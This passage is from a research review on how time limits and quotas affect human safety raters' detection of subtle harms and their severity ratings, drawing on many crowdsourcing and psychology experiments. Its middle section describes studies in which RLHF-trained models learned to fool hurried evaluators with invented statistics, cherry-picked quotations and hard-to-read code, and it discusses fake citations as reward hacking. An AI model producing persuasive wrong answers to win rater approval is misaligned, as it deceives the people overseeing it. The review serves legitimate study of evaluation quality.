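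Without a limit, the typical worker spent about 13 seconds on a document, and the combined ratings of five American workers had a kappa of 0.50. Kappa was 0.47 when the document disappeared after 30 seconds and 0.49 when it disappeared after 15, so these limits made almost no difference. In a separate test with other documents, kappa was 0.52 at 15 seconds and 0.51 at seven, but fell to 0.39 at three.

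Results clearly improved only when the researchers required workers to keep the document open for the full time. Kappa for the American workers then rose to 0.61 at 30 seconds. But half of the workers had spent about 13 seconds or less when they were free to choose, so for most people the rule added time, and it probably helped by preventing them from rushing. The best length is also uncertain, because kappa was 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds, and the number of workers per document differed too.

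Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, ran a similar test in a laboratory. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 newspaper articles. Longer time limits hardly improved accuracy, although there was plenty of room for improvement. Average accuracy was 70% with a limit of 15 seconds, 70% with 30 and 72% with 60, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Half of the articles were relevant, so guessing would have scored 50%.

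Relevance may be unusually easy to judge in a hurry. In half of the tasks, Rahbariasl showed people only the paragraph that software had picked as most relevant, and they did at least as well as with the full article (72% against 70%). One good paragraph is usually enough to show what an article is about. But a harmful reply may have only one bad paragraph in ten, and the rater doesn't know in advance which one it is.

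### Effort without a timer

Employers often have records of how long each answer took, but without an experiment these are a poor guide to the effect of time. *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020) reports that labels were significantly worse when workers spent less than 90 seconds on a task, and that spending longer than that made no difference. But the fastest workers may have been the least careful, in which case forcing them to wait would not have helped much.

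Records can also make slowness look harmful. In an older set of image labels from about 2,500 people who had no time limit, Lim and colleagues found that 95% of the people took longer on average over their wrong answers than over their right ones. People slow down when an image is difficult, and difficult images produce more errors. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) compares workers who judged the same item. Those who took longer did better on some items, worse on others and about the same on the rest, which an average over all items would hide.

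Quality can also fall without a time limit when an item takes more work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked crowd workers to draw a box around every face in 140 pictures, each with 1 to 14 faces. When a picture had more faces, workers spent less time on each one, missed more of them and drew the boxes less accurately. They also did worse on small faces.

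Pay could be part of the reason. Workers earned 16 cents for any picture with one to seven faces, so a seventh face earned them nothing extra. But when the researchers paid 4 cents per face, the average score for the boxes fell from 73.7 to 69.1 out of 100. Showing workers their mistakes on some pictures with known answers did help, raising the score to 75.5. Raters are in a similar situation when a long conversation contains several problems, or when a form asks about 16 kinds of harm. If they behave like these workers, they will find a smaller share of the problems in the conversations that have the most.

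Tiredness does not seem to make crowd workers much less accurate over long periods. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed people who had completed at least 100 tasks in one of three large labelling projects, which ran for three to nine months. Average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing parts of pictures, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a majority of other workers, so an error that most workers shared would not count. However, the researchers checked 1,000 of the majority decisions themselves and agreed with 98.2%.

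This counts against the simple idea that repetitive work wears people down until they stop caring, but it is much weaker evidence about work under a quota. Hata and colleagues deliberately allowed 2.5 hours for tasks that took about four minutes, and workers could stop whenever they liked. A moderator who has to finish a shift at a set pace has neither the spare time nor the option to stop. People who tired of the work could also leave before reaching 100 tasks.

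Hata and colleagues also varied how good work had to be to be accepted. Under a stricter standard, workers carried on at their usual level and those who fell below the standard tended to quit, so a strict audit may work mainly by changing who stays. If workers had been doing only enough to get paid, the stricter standard should have made them try harder.

One measure did fall slightly over workers' time on the project. The share of two-word phrases in their picture descriptions that were not repeats went from 82.4% to 78.4%. The descriptions were still correct, but they became more alike. That would matter little for a rater who answers yes or no, but a red teamer who developed the same habit would keep trying familiar attacks, and a count of successful attacks might not reveal it.

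### What a vote can repair

Fast labelling often gives good results because several people label each item and their errors partly cancel out. Suppose five raters judge the same harmful reply independently, and each has a 70% chance of catching the harm. A majority catches it if at least three of them do, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the same sum gives 31.7%, so the majority does worse than a single rater. Adding raters widens the gap between the majority and a single rater. With 25 raters, the majority has a 98.3% chance of being right if each rater has a 70% chance, and a 15.4% chance if each has a 40% chance.

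Raters can do worse than a coin toss at catching harmful replies because a rater who notices nothing wrong approves the reply. If the harm is in the last paragraph and 60% of hurried raters never get that far, at most 40% of them can catch it.

Real batches contain both obvious and subtle harms. Suppose that 75 of 100 harms are obvious, and a hurried rater has an 80% chance of catching each one. The other 25 are subtle, and the rater's chance of catching each falls to 40%.

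| Harms | Caught by one rater | Caught by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 75 obvious | 60 | 71 |
| 25 subtle | 10 | 8 |
| All 100 | 70 | 79 |

With voting, the team catches fewer subtle harms than one hurried rater would alone. An employer who looked only at the total would think that voting had undone much of the damage from rushing.

In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, each worker saw the pictures in a different order, so lapses of attention made workers miss different pictures, and others could catch what one had missed. Raising the number of workers from five to ten increased recall for the motorcycle scenes from 83% to 96%. But 72% of the pictures that the method missed were unusual examples of their kind, which people are slower to recognise. Varying the order can't help with those, because they are hard for everyone.

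Lim and colleagues report even better results from voting. When they combined the answers of three people who had seen each photograph for a tenth of a second, the agreed labels were 99.6% correct. That figure covers only the 161 of 250 photographs on which people agreed. The researchers sensibly suggest showing the rest again for longer. People chose from ten breeds, so those who were wrong often gave different answers and failed to form a majority. A yes-or-no safety question has only one wrong answer, so raters who miss a harm for different reasons all vote "harmless", and five votes always produce a majority.

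An employer could instead act on fewer votes. If a single flag out of five is enough, raters who each have a 40% chance of catching a subtle harm will together have a 92% chance of catching it. This also causes more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the group will flag 23% of them, compared with about 0.1% under majority voting. Someone with more time then has to review all the flagged replies.

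With a fixed budget, an employer can buy many quick judgements or a few slow ones. Maddalena and colleagues compared these options by dividing 150 seconds of working time per document among different numbers of workers. Among American workers, kappa was 0.54 with 25 people given six seconds each, 0.61 with five people given 30 seconds, and 0.48 with three people given 50 seconds. The 0.61 was the highest result for American workers. Among Indian workers, the same divisions gave 0.38, 0.50 and 0.49, and the highest kappa was 0.53, with six people given 25 seconds each. The figures vary too erratically to establish the ideal number of workers.

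For subtle harms, the better use of the money probably depends on whether any rater can find the harm within the time limit. If some can, extra raters and a low threshold for flagging will help. But if looking up a safe dose takes longer than the limit, all five raters will probably pass a reply that recommends a dangerous dose. The employer will see a unanimous vote, which looks more trustworthy than a split one.

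## Experiments on finding subtle problems in limited time

In most labelling experiments, people can recognise what they are looking for at a glance. A few researchers have timed people on faults that take reading, checking or thought to find, such as a wrong answer about a long story, a bug in a computer program or a false news headline. Nobody in these experiments had to judge harm, but the work is closer to safety evaluation than labelling pictures is.

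### What "systematically missed" would mean

Raters would miss more subtle harms than obvious ones even with unlimited time, since that is roughly what "subtle" means. Time pressure therefore hurts detection of subtle harms more only if the same limit increases the miss rate more for them than for obvious ones.

Suppose that raters with no time limit catch 95 of 100 obvious harms and 70 of 100 subtle ones. If a time limit lowers these figures to 90 and 50, raters miss 5 more obvious harms and 20 more subtle ones, and the claim holds. If it lowers them to 75 and 50, raters miss 20 more of each, and the claim fails. Timed raters miss half of the subtle harms in both cases, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart without an untimed group.

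An experimenter also has to count false alarms. In the textbook model of two overlapping bell curves, suppose obvious harms average 3 standard deviations above harmless items and subtle harms average 1.5. A rater who flags everything more than 1 standard deviation above the harmless average catches 97.7% of the obvious harms and 69.1% of the subtle ones. If a time limit leads the rater to raise that threshold to 1.5, the rater catches 93.3% and 50.0%. Detection falls much more for subtle harms, but false alarms also fall, from 15.9% to 6.7% of harmless items, because the rater can still tell harmful from harmless as well as before. An employer could reverse this kind of loss by changing the instructions, without giving anyone more time.

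Finally, someone has to decide which items are subtle before seeing how hurried raters do on them. Otherwise the result is partly true by definition. The best-known experiment of this kind has this problem.

### Reading a long story in 45 seconds

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) describe a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. They wanted to test how well AI systems understand long texts, so they needed questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They paid writers a bonus for each clear question that most readers got wrong when rushed.

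To identify those questions, the researchers gave every question to five timed readers, who could study it and its four possible answers for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. At 240 words a minute, even the shortest text takes more than six minutes to read. Other readers, from the same pool of 45 crowd workers, read a whole text without a time limit and then answered all 20 questions about it.

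Timed readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. Untimed readers chose it 91.2% of the time, so the limit lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. The researchers had also mixed in questions of their own that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a certain line. Timed readers got 83.8% of these right, so they were making an effort.

No one answered the quick-search questions without a time limit, but untimed readers could have scored at most 100%. The limit therefore lowered scores by at most about 16 points on these questions, whose answers were easy to find, compared with 43 points on the rest. This large difference fits the pattern that the claim predicts. But the researchers wrote the quick-search questions to suit the time limit, and the writers of the other questions had a financial reason to defeat it. The result shows that people in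 a hurry can miss the answers in a reading task, but not how often this happens with ordinary material.

Pang and colleagues also divided their questions by difficulty, which gives weaker evidence. They call a question hard if at least three of its five timed readers got it wrong, and 49.9% of the questions are hard by that rule. If all the questions were equally difficult and every reader had a 48.2% chance of answering each one correctly, about 53% would still be labeled hard by chance. The label does carry some information, because new readers with no time limit also did worse on the hard questions. A majority of three such readers chose the right answer on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others. Still, some of the hard questions are probably of ordinary difficulty and were missed by chance.

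Researchers have since used the hard questions to study how people might supervise AI systems, for example in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Citing these questions as proof that time pressure keeps people from finding difficult answers is circular, because time pressure was used to classify them as hard.

Timed readers also got better with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The researchers think the readers learned new ways to search the text. A time limit may likewise affect experienced moderators less than beginners, at least when the harmful content contains words they can search for.

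### When doubling the time does nothing

According to the theory section, accuracy should jump when a limit becomes long enough for the rater to reach the harmful sentence or finish a fact check, so extending a limit that is far too short should achieve little. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) happened to test this in a pilot for a different experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They used stories of about 5,000 words from a draft of the same collection, with two possible answers per question instead of four, and gave crowd workers 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

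Doubling the time from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference. At 240 words a minute, a worker can read 5% of the story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers got nine in ten of such questions right, which suggests that the timed workers needed longer, though an employer who ran the same test might conclude that they already had enough time. Parrish and colleagues say that 120 seconds may still have been too short, but they would then have expected the results to vary more from worker to worker. They also changed the limits between rounds of the pilot, so practice and different questions may have affected the comparison.

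In the main experiment, 194 workers had 90 seconds each, and most answered early. Those who saw only the story took a median of 69 seconds. Others also saw short extracts that a person who knew the story had picked to support each answer. These workers took 54 seconds and were more accurate, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right passage. Adding a written argument for each answer did not improve accuracy further.

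One result from Parrish and colleagues is another reason to distrust the "hard" label. Some of the wrong answers had previously fooled timed readers. Others had not, but people who had read the whole story found them the most tempting. Workers who were given only the story scored 70.2% when the wrong answer was of the first kind and 62.5% when it was of the second. The researchers had expected the opposite and say they have no compelling explanation.

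### Persuasive answers and a three-minute limit

Unlike a story, an AI system may have learned to make a wrong answer look right. Many developers train their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The scores usually come from a preference model trained on such ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, the model being trained may earn a better score by making those errors rather than by making fewer errors.

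Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY texts and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the program.

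The researchers had already dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model or worked carelessly, and they paid more for correct judgements. Each person judged answers from both the pre-RLHF and post-RLHF models without knowing which was which. The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a scoring program that imitated judgements of similar arguments and once with one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

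| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scored on similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, scored on general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a false positive, but here it counts as a miss, like a harmful reply that an evaluator fails to catch. They counted misses only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions does not explain the increase. After training, people approved the models' answers more often, although the models had barely become more accurate.

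The errors became subtler after training. Before it, the story model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. The programming model's code contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first and became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One student ran four tests, all of which the program passed, and declared it correct with full confidence, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the complete set.

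This experiment comes close to showing that people with little time miss subtle faults more than obvious ones. It doesn't show that the lack of time is the cause, because everyone worked under a limit. The limits do seem to have mattered, since people used the full three minutes on the stories and averaged 540 of the 600 seconds allowed on programs written before training and 558 on those written after it. With more time they might have caught more faults, or they might have run a few more simple tests and become surer of the wrong conclusion.

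### Does the result hold up?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The story model had received only the opening of each text. When they used another AI system to compare the shortened texts with the full ones, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The scoring program had received none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The model therefore had little to learn except how to persuade.

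The critics then repeated the training with general preferences, giving both programs the full text and using a newer model that could handle the length. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they used the shortened texts again with the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because human evaluators also have limited information.

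The critics repeated only one of the three kinds of training and did not repeat the part with human judges. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as Wen and colleagues reported, but they cast less doubt on the finding about people. Careful readers with three minutes and the text still approved about two-thirds of a set of persuasive wrong answers, even if a bug rather than realistic training made those answers persuasive.

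*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the experiment as the closest earlier result to its own subject, AI systems that invent their sources. According to the paper, an answer that looks well sourced differs from one that is well sourced "only when someone checks", and checking is the expensive step that developers leave out when they collect people's preferences. An invented source is a clear example of a subtle fault, because a rater who has no time to look it up sees the same thing they would if the source were real.

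### A second look at a headline

Sometimes people need only time to think. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 1,012 people 16 published headlines each, half of them false, and asked whether each described something that had actually happened. About 600 people answered every headline twice. They first answered within seven seconds, the average reading time in an earlier test, while memorising a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and answered without the time limit or the dots. The remaining 400 or so answered once, without a time limit.

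People believed false headlines more often in their hurried answers than in their considered ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. The published estimates imply that a second look cut the odds of believing a false headline by about a third, so if 40% of people believed one at first, about 31% would still believe it afterwards. Another 623 people, who judged politically neutral headlines, also became better at telling true from false when they had time.

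These results resemble Shevchenko and colleagues' finding that a reading limit mainly made false headlines more believable. Sultan and colleagues instead found more errors of both kinds. There is some sign of that here too, since hurried people were also less willing than those who answered once at leisure to believe true headlines that clashed with their politics. A hurried safety rater might similarly flag a harmless reply because it expresses an unwelcome opinion.

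The experiment can't separate the effect of the seven-second limit from that of memorising dots, and it doesn't compare subtle falsehoods with obvious ones. It does show that people can correct some of their misses by thinking again, without looking anything up, although this would not expose an invented source or a wrong dose.

The correction was also incomplete. On neutral headlines and headlines that clashed with their politics, people who first gave a hurried answer ended up less accurate than people who answered only once. They seem to have stayed partly attached to their first answer. If raters behave the same way, letting them reconsider a quick verdict will recover only part of the lost accuracy.

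### Why slow decisions don't prove the point

Employers who record decision times may assume that a time limit would spoil the slowest decisions. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) has unusually good data on which decisions are slow. Davidson showed 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts each and asked them to choose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy modelled on the platform X's. The posts varied in topic, swearing, author, replies, number of likes and which insult or slur they contained, if any.

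People took 31% longer to compare two posts when both contained the same slur, or when neither contained one, than when the posts differed in this respect. They were fastest when one post contained a racist or homophobic slur and the other was inoffensive. Two posts with no slur took 69% longer to compare than an inoffensive post and a racist one. According to Davidson, a difference in slurs gives people a shortcut, and without it they have to weigh the topic, the replies and the other details.

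Davidson also gave the pairs to six reasoning models, AI systems that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and measured the length of those steps. The models wrote 51% to 306% more when the two posts matched in their slurs. For single decisions, the length of a model's reasoning correlated only weakly with the time a person took (0.15 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. People and models therefore slow down for the same kinds of case, although individuals vary a great deal. Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning to help pick out cases for human review.

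No one in this experiment had a time limit, and the choices had no correct answers, so it can't show that hurrying causes errors. Slowness alone wouldn't show this either, because people can spend a long time on a decision without improving it. A slower decision can even lose less accuracy when time is cut. A rater who is free to choose how long to spend, with boundaries 4 units from the starting point, takes an average of 15.8 units of time on a near toss-up with a drift rate of 0.05 and 11.1 on a subtle harm with a drift rate of 0.3. By the formula for a fixed time limit, cutting the time from 16 units to 4 lowers accuracy on the toss-up by only 4 percentage points, from 58% to 54%, but lowers it by 16 points on the subtle harm.

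In Davidson's data, people may sometimes have been choosing between posts that were about equally bad. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned the longest, it made the same choice as the person in only 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, and chance would give 50%.

Fast decisions can also be wrong. A moderator who notices nothing odd about a coded insult will pass it in a few seconds. Long decision times show which cases people find difficult, but the most dangerous subtle harms may be the ones that seem easy to judge.

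### Which experiments show a larger loss on subtle items

Four experiments, three of them from the previous section, allow a rough comparison of how the same change in time affects easier and subtler items. Losses are in percentage points of recall for Krishna and colleagues and of accuracy for the others.

| Experiment | Change in time | Loss on easier items | Loss on subtler items |
|---|---|---|---|
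| Krishna and colleagues | Unhurried to 0.1 seconds | 5 (dogs) | 15 to 16 (two kinds of scene) |
| Lim and colleagues | 1 second to 0.1 seconds | 9.5 (all photographs) | 26 (photographs where the dog looks small) |
| Chang and colleagues | Careful to quick | 0 (digits) | 5 (clothing), 2 (Japanese characters) |
| Pang and colleagues | Unlimited to 45 seconds | At most 16 (quick-search questions) | 43 (writers' questions) |

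All the differences are in the same direction, and the two largest are hard to explain by chance alone. However, Lim and colleagues' and Chang and colleagues' experiments had small samples, and Pang and colleagues' writers tried to write questions that people could not answer in the time allowed. Krishna and colleagues used more workers per picture in the hurried condition, which, if anything, should have reduced the losses.

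The pattern is therefore fairly well supported for noticing things in pictures and finding answers in long texts. It may extend to harmful replies, which raters also have to read and search, but this is only a reasonable guess. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people more or less time to label hate speech, toxic comments or the safety of AI replies. There also seems to be none on implicit hate, which contains no slurs, or on coded language, although a specialised study of either may have been missed.

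Two experiments on content moderation studied related questions but did not test time limits. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) measured the speed of professional moderators, who rarely appear in published research, according to the paper. Structured explanations of why a post might be hateful reduced their decision time by 7.4%, while general explanations, which they often ignored, had no effect on speed. *HateBuffer* (2025) had people moderate 100 comments for an invented news site and rate how hateful each one was, but varied only how the comments appeared on screen. Randomly assigning time limits in either experiment would have helped show how they affect the quality of evaluation.

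Deciding which answers count as misses is harder. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 crowd workers to label tweets directed at women. Workers' politics, personality and attitudes to women affected both how often they called a tweet hateful and how often they agreed with experts. Random assignment would even out these differences, but it would not establish which labels are correct. Hettiachchi's team says that even the experts' labels are not the truth, since people define hate speech differently.

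Coded language also complicates these experiments, because some raters know the code and others don't. A rater who knows a coded insult may catch it at once, while one who doesn't will probably miss it whether they have ten seconds or ten minutes, unless they use the extra time to look it up. If an experimenter averaged the two groups together, a time limit could appear to have almost no effect, even if it had stopped every rater who would otherwise have looked up the phrase.

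## How hurry may change severity ratings

The experiments so far tested whether people notice a problem. A rater who notices one may also have to judge how severe it is, and can get that wrong. For example, a rater might spot that a chatbot has recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine but rate the severity only 2 out of 5, which would put the reply far down a list of faults sorted from worst to mildest.

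In theory, hurried raters could fall back on the usual score, rate everything higher to be safe, or judge by tone instead of content. The evidence on each comes from related tasks. No published study seems to have randomly given people more or less time to rate the severity of AI outputs, though a specialised one may exist.

### What the scales measure

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analyse judgements of AI-generated images. Trained raters followed written guidelines and marked each image as safe or unsafe. Crowd workers scored the same images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) according to their own views.

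The researchers measured how well the crowd's scores separated the images trained raters had called unsafe from those they had called safe, and whether each step up the scale corresponded to a higher chance that a trained rater had called the image unsafe. Latinx and East Asian workers separated the images about as well as other groups, but their steps up the scale matched the guidelines less closely. That doesn't make their scores wrong. When the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead, Black workers matched it least, and the paper warns against using its measures to exclude any group. But the result does show that people can be good at telling harmful images from harmless ones even when a 3 from them indicates little more harm than a 2. Common accuracy statistics mostly reflected how well workers separated the images and were barely affected by how they used the steps,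 so an employer who relied on them could miss a decline in the quality of severity ratings.

Some scales leave less to the rater's judgment. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) sorts content into low and high severity by type. Content about self-harm is low severity if it is news, academic material, statistics or resources for victims, and high severity otherwise. A rubric in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reserves its worst score for explicit harm and puts "subtle harassment" and "implicit bias" in a milder class. Anyone who follows that rubric will rate subtle harms as less severe, even with unlimited time.

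### Falling back on the usual score

Suppose a rater's items usually average 2 on a five-point scale, and a quick read suggests that the next one is a 5. Quick reads are unreliable and 5s are rare, so a sensible guess lies somewhere in between:

rating = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/T)

The evidence is the score that this item alone suggests, and w is the weight the rater gives it, between 0 and 1. T is the reading time in minutes. τ² (tau squared) is the variance of true severity across items. σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the error in a one-minute reading, and it is divided by T because errors partly cancel over a longer reading.

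If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, then after four minutes w is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and an item that looks like a 5 is rated 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. After one minute, w is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the rating is 2.6. The rating of an item that looks like a 1 is 1.5 after four minutes and 1.8 after one. With less time, the gap between the two ratings shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, an effect known as compression.

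A rater who does this minimizes the average squared error if severity and errors both follow bell curves, so the practice isn't careless. But it causes trouble when someone acts on the ratings. If a safety team reviews everything rated 3 or higher, an item with a true severity of 5 has an 84% chance of reaching the team when raters read for four minutes, and a 16% chance when they read for one. The team can't detect this drop from the average rating across all items, which stays at 2.

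Hurry can make raters seem to agree more even when they agree much less about which items are worse. In this model, the difference between two raters' scores for the same item has a standard deviation of 0.71 points after four minutes and 0.57 after one, because hurried raters both stay close to 2. But the correlation between their scores falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Real raters may not behave like this. Mishra and colleagues list a preference for the middle of the scale as a known rating bias, but they also note that some raters use only the two ends. Hurry could encourage that habit too, since choosing between 0 and 4 takes less thought than choosing between 2 and 3. No study seems to have tested either habit under time limits.

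### Rating high to be safe

The penalties that lead raters to flag doubtful items can also lead them to rate severity too high. Say that underrating an item by a point costs the rater nine times as much as overrating it by a point. The cheapest rating is then the one that the true severity has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The less the rater has read, the further that lies above the best guess. With the same numbers as before, the ratings are:

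| Score the evidence suggests | Best guess, 4 minutes | Best guess, 1 minute | Safe rating, 4 minutes | Safe rating, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

When hurried, a rater who errs on the side of caution rates the milder items higher but still rates the severe one lower. The safety team would then have more items to review and less idea of which to read first.

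No study seems to have penalized raters for missing bad cases and then measured their severity ratings under time pressure. The closest evidence is about how people's standards change when bad cases become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Students who saw a steady mix of proposals didn't change how often they rejected the ambiguous ones.

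The same thing happened with dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish ones blue, even when the researchers told them to stay consistent and paid them to do so. If safety raters behave similarly, they will judge borderline replies more harshly as a model improves, and the ratings will understate the improvement.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged coloured dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue and missed more of the dots that were actually blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed,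 so their decision threshold had moved.

The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that their mistakes are increasingly false alarms. If so, frequent audits could make raters too reluctant to flag rare harms, unless the penalty for a miss is large enough to outweigh the more numerous false alarms. The stricter standard seemed to persist for a while after feedback stopped.

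Neither study varied the time allowed. The students could take as long as they liked over each proposal, and every dot appeared for half a second. But both studies show that standards can shift considerably for reasons other than time. A company that introduces a quota just as its model becomes safer could easily blame the quota for a shift caused by harm becoming rarer.

### Crude replies and polite ones

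Raters can spot swearing at a glance but may need minutes to find the danger in a polite reply. If hurried raters go by what they see first, they will overrate the severity of crude but fairly harmless replies and underrate the severity of polite, dangerous ones. These errors could cancel out in the average rating.

Wording affects severity ratings. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, people who saw 50 hateful comments in their original form rated their severity at 3.94 on average, compared with 3.56 to 3.66 in the groups that saw altered versions, for example with the offensive phrases reworded. The first group may not have overrated the comments, because crude wording is part of what makes an insult hurtful. *Ordinary citizens are more severe towards verbal than nonverbal hate-motivated incidents* reports harsher judgements of verbal incidents even when the consequences were identical, so the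 words themselves seem to affect how severely people judge an incident.

It is less clear whether hurry makes people rely more on wording. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment on software purchasing in which people under time pressure concentrated on higher-level topics, while people without it put more effort into the details. Raters in a hurry might plausibly do the same and take in a reply's subject and tone before its dosage figures, but deciding what software to buy is very different from judging harm.

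### Moral judgement against the clock

Rating severity is partly a moral judgement, and psychologists have tested how people make moral judgements under time pressure. Many of the tests concern the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that a fast emotional reaction makes people recoil from hands-on violence, while slower reasoning lets them weigh the consequences. Applied to severity ratings, the theory implies that hurry would make vivid, personal harms seem worse, but not remote ones.

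Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, had 67 students read dilemmas such as whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to save the rest. Half had at most eight seconds to answer, and the others had to wait three minutes before answering. When the dilemma involved deliberately using force on one person to save others, hurried students rejected the action 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who waited. Other dilemmas showed no clear difference. The researchers simply told another 80 students either to answer quickly or to think carefully, and found almost the same gap (50% against 32%).

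An extra group spent the three minutes on a distraction instead of thinking about the dilemma, and also rejected the action 31% of the time. A pause may therefore help even if people don't use it to deliberate. But the groups had only 33 to 40 members each, and the effect comes entirely from three dilemmas.

A much larger experiment didn't find it. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, who had to either answer within 35 seconds or wait 35 seconds before answering. People accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of cases under the limit and 45.3% after the wait, a difference that could be due to chance. In one dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a footbridge. Hurried people accepted this more often (25% against 15%),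 the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In the lifeboat dilemma, they accepted the sacrifice slightly less often (46% against 51%).

Perhaps the 35-second limit was too long to hurry anyone much. Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 27 seconds just to read a dilemma, and those under pressure then answered in about three seconds. Because reading took so long, a 35-second wait may also have left little time to think. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure made people more intuitive, but with a different puzzle and a seven-second limit. A weak difference between the groups could explain why the overall result was close to zero, but not why the footbridge result was clearly in the wrong direction.

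These experiments therefore give no reliable reason to expect hurried raters to be harsher or more lenient overall. Participants also answered only yes or no, whereas a rater using a severity scale may be certain that a reply is wrong but unsure whether it deserves a 3 or a 5.

### What the rater has already seen

A quota also determines how much harmful material a rater sees in a day. Someone who reviews 400 items instead of 200 gets twice the exposure. If repeated exposure dulls people's reactions, raters with higher quotas could give lower severity ratings even to items they had enough time to read.

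In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found that people who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of calling a new comment toxic as people who had not. If 40% of people without that experience would call a comment toxic, about 34% of those with it would. The researchers suggest that witnesses compare new comments with worse ones they have seen. People who had been targets of such content were more likely to call a comment toxic, with 1.48 times the odds of people who had not been targets. Participants answered the questions about their experience after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced their answers.

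*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) also links frequent exposure with lower sensitivity, largely through surveys. But surveys can't rule out that people who are less bothered by hate speech are more willing to spend time where it is common.

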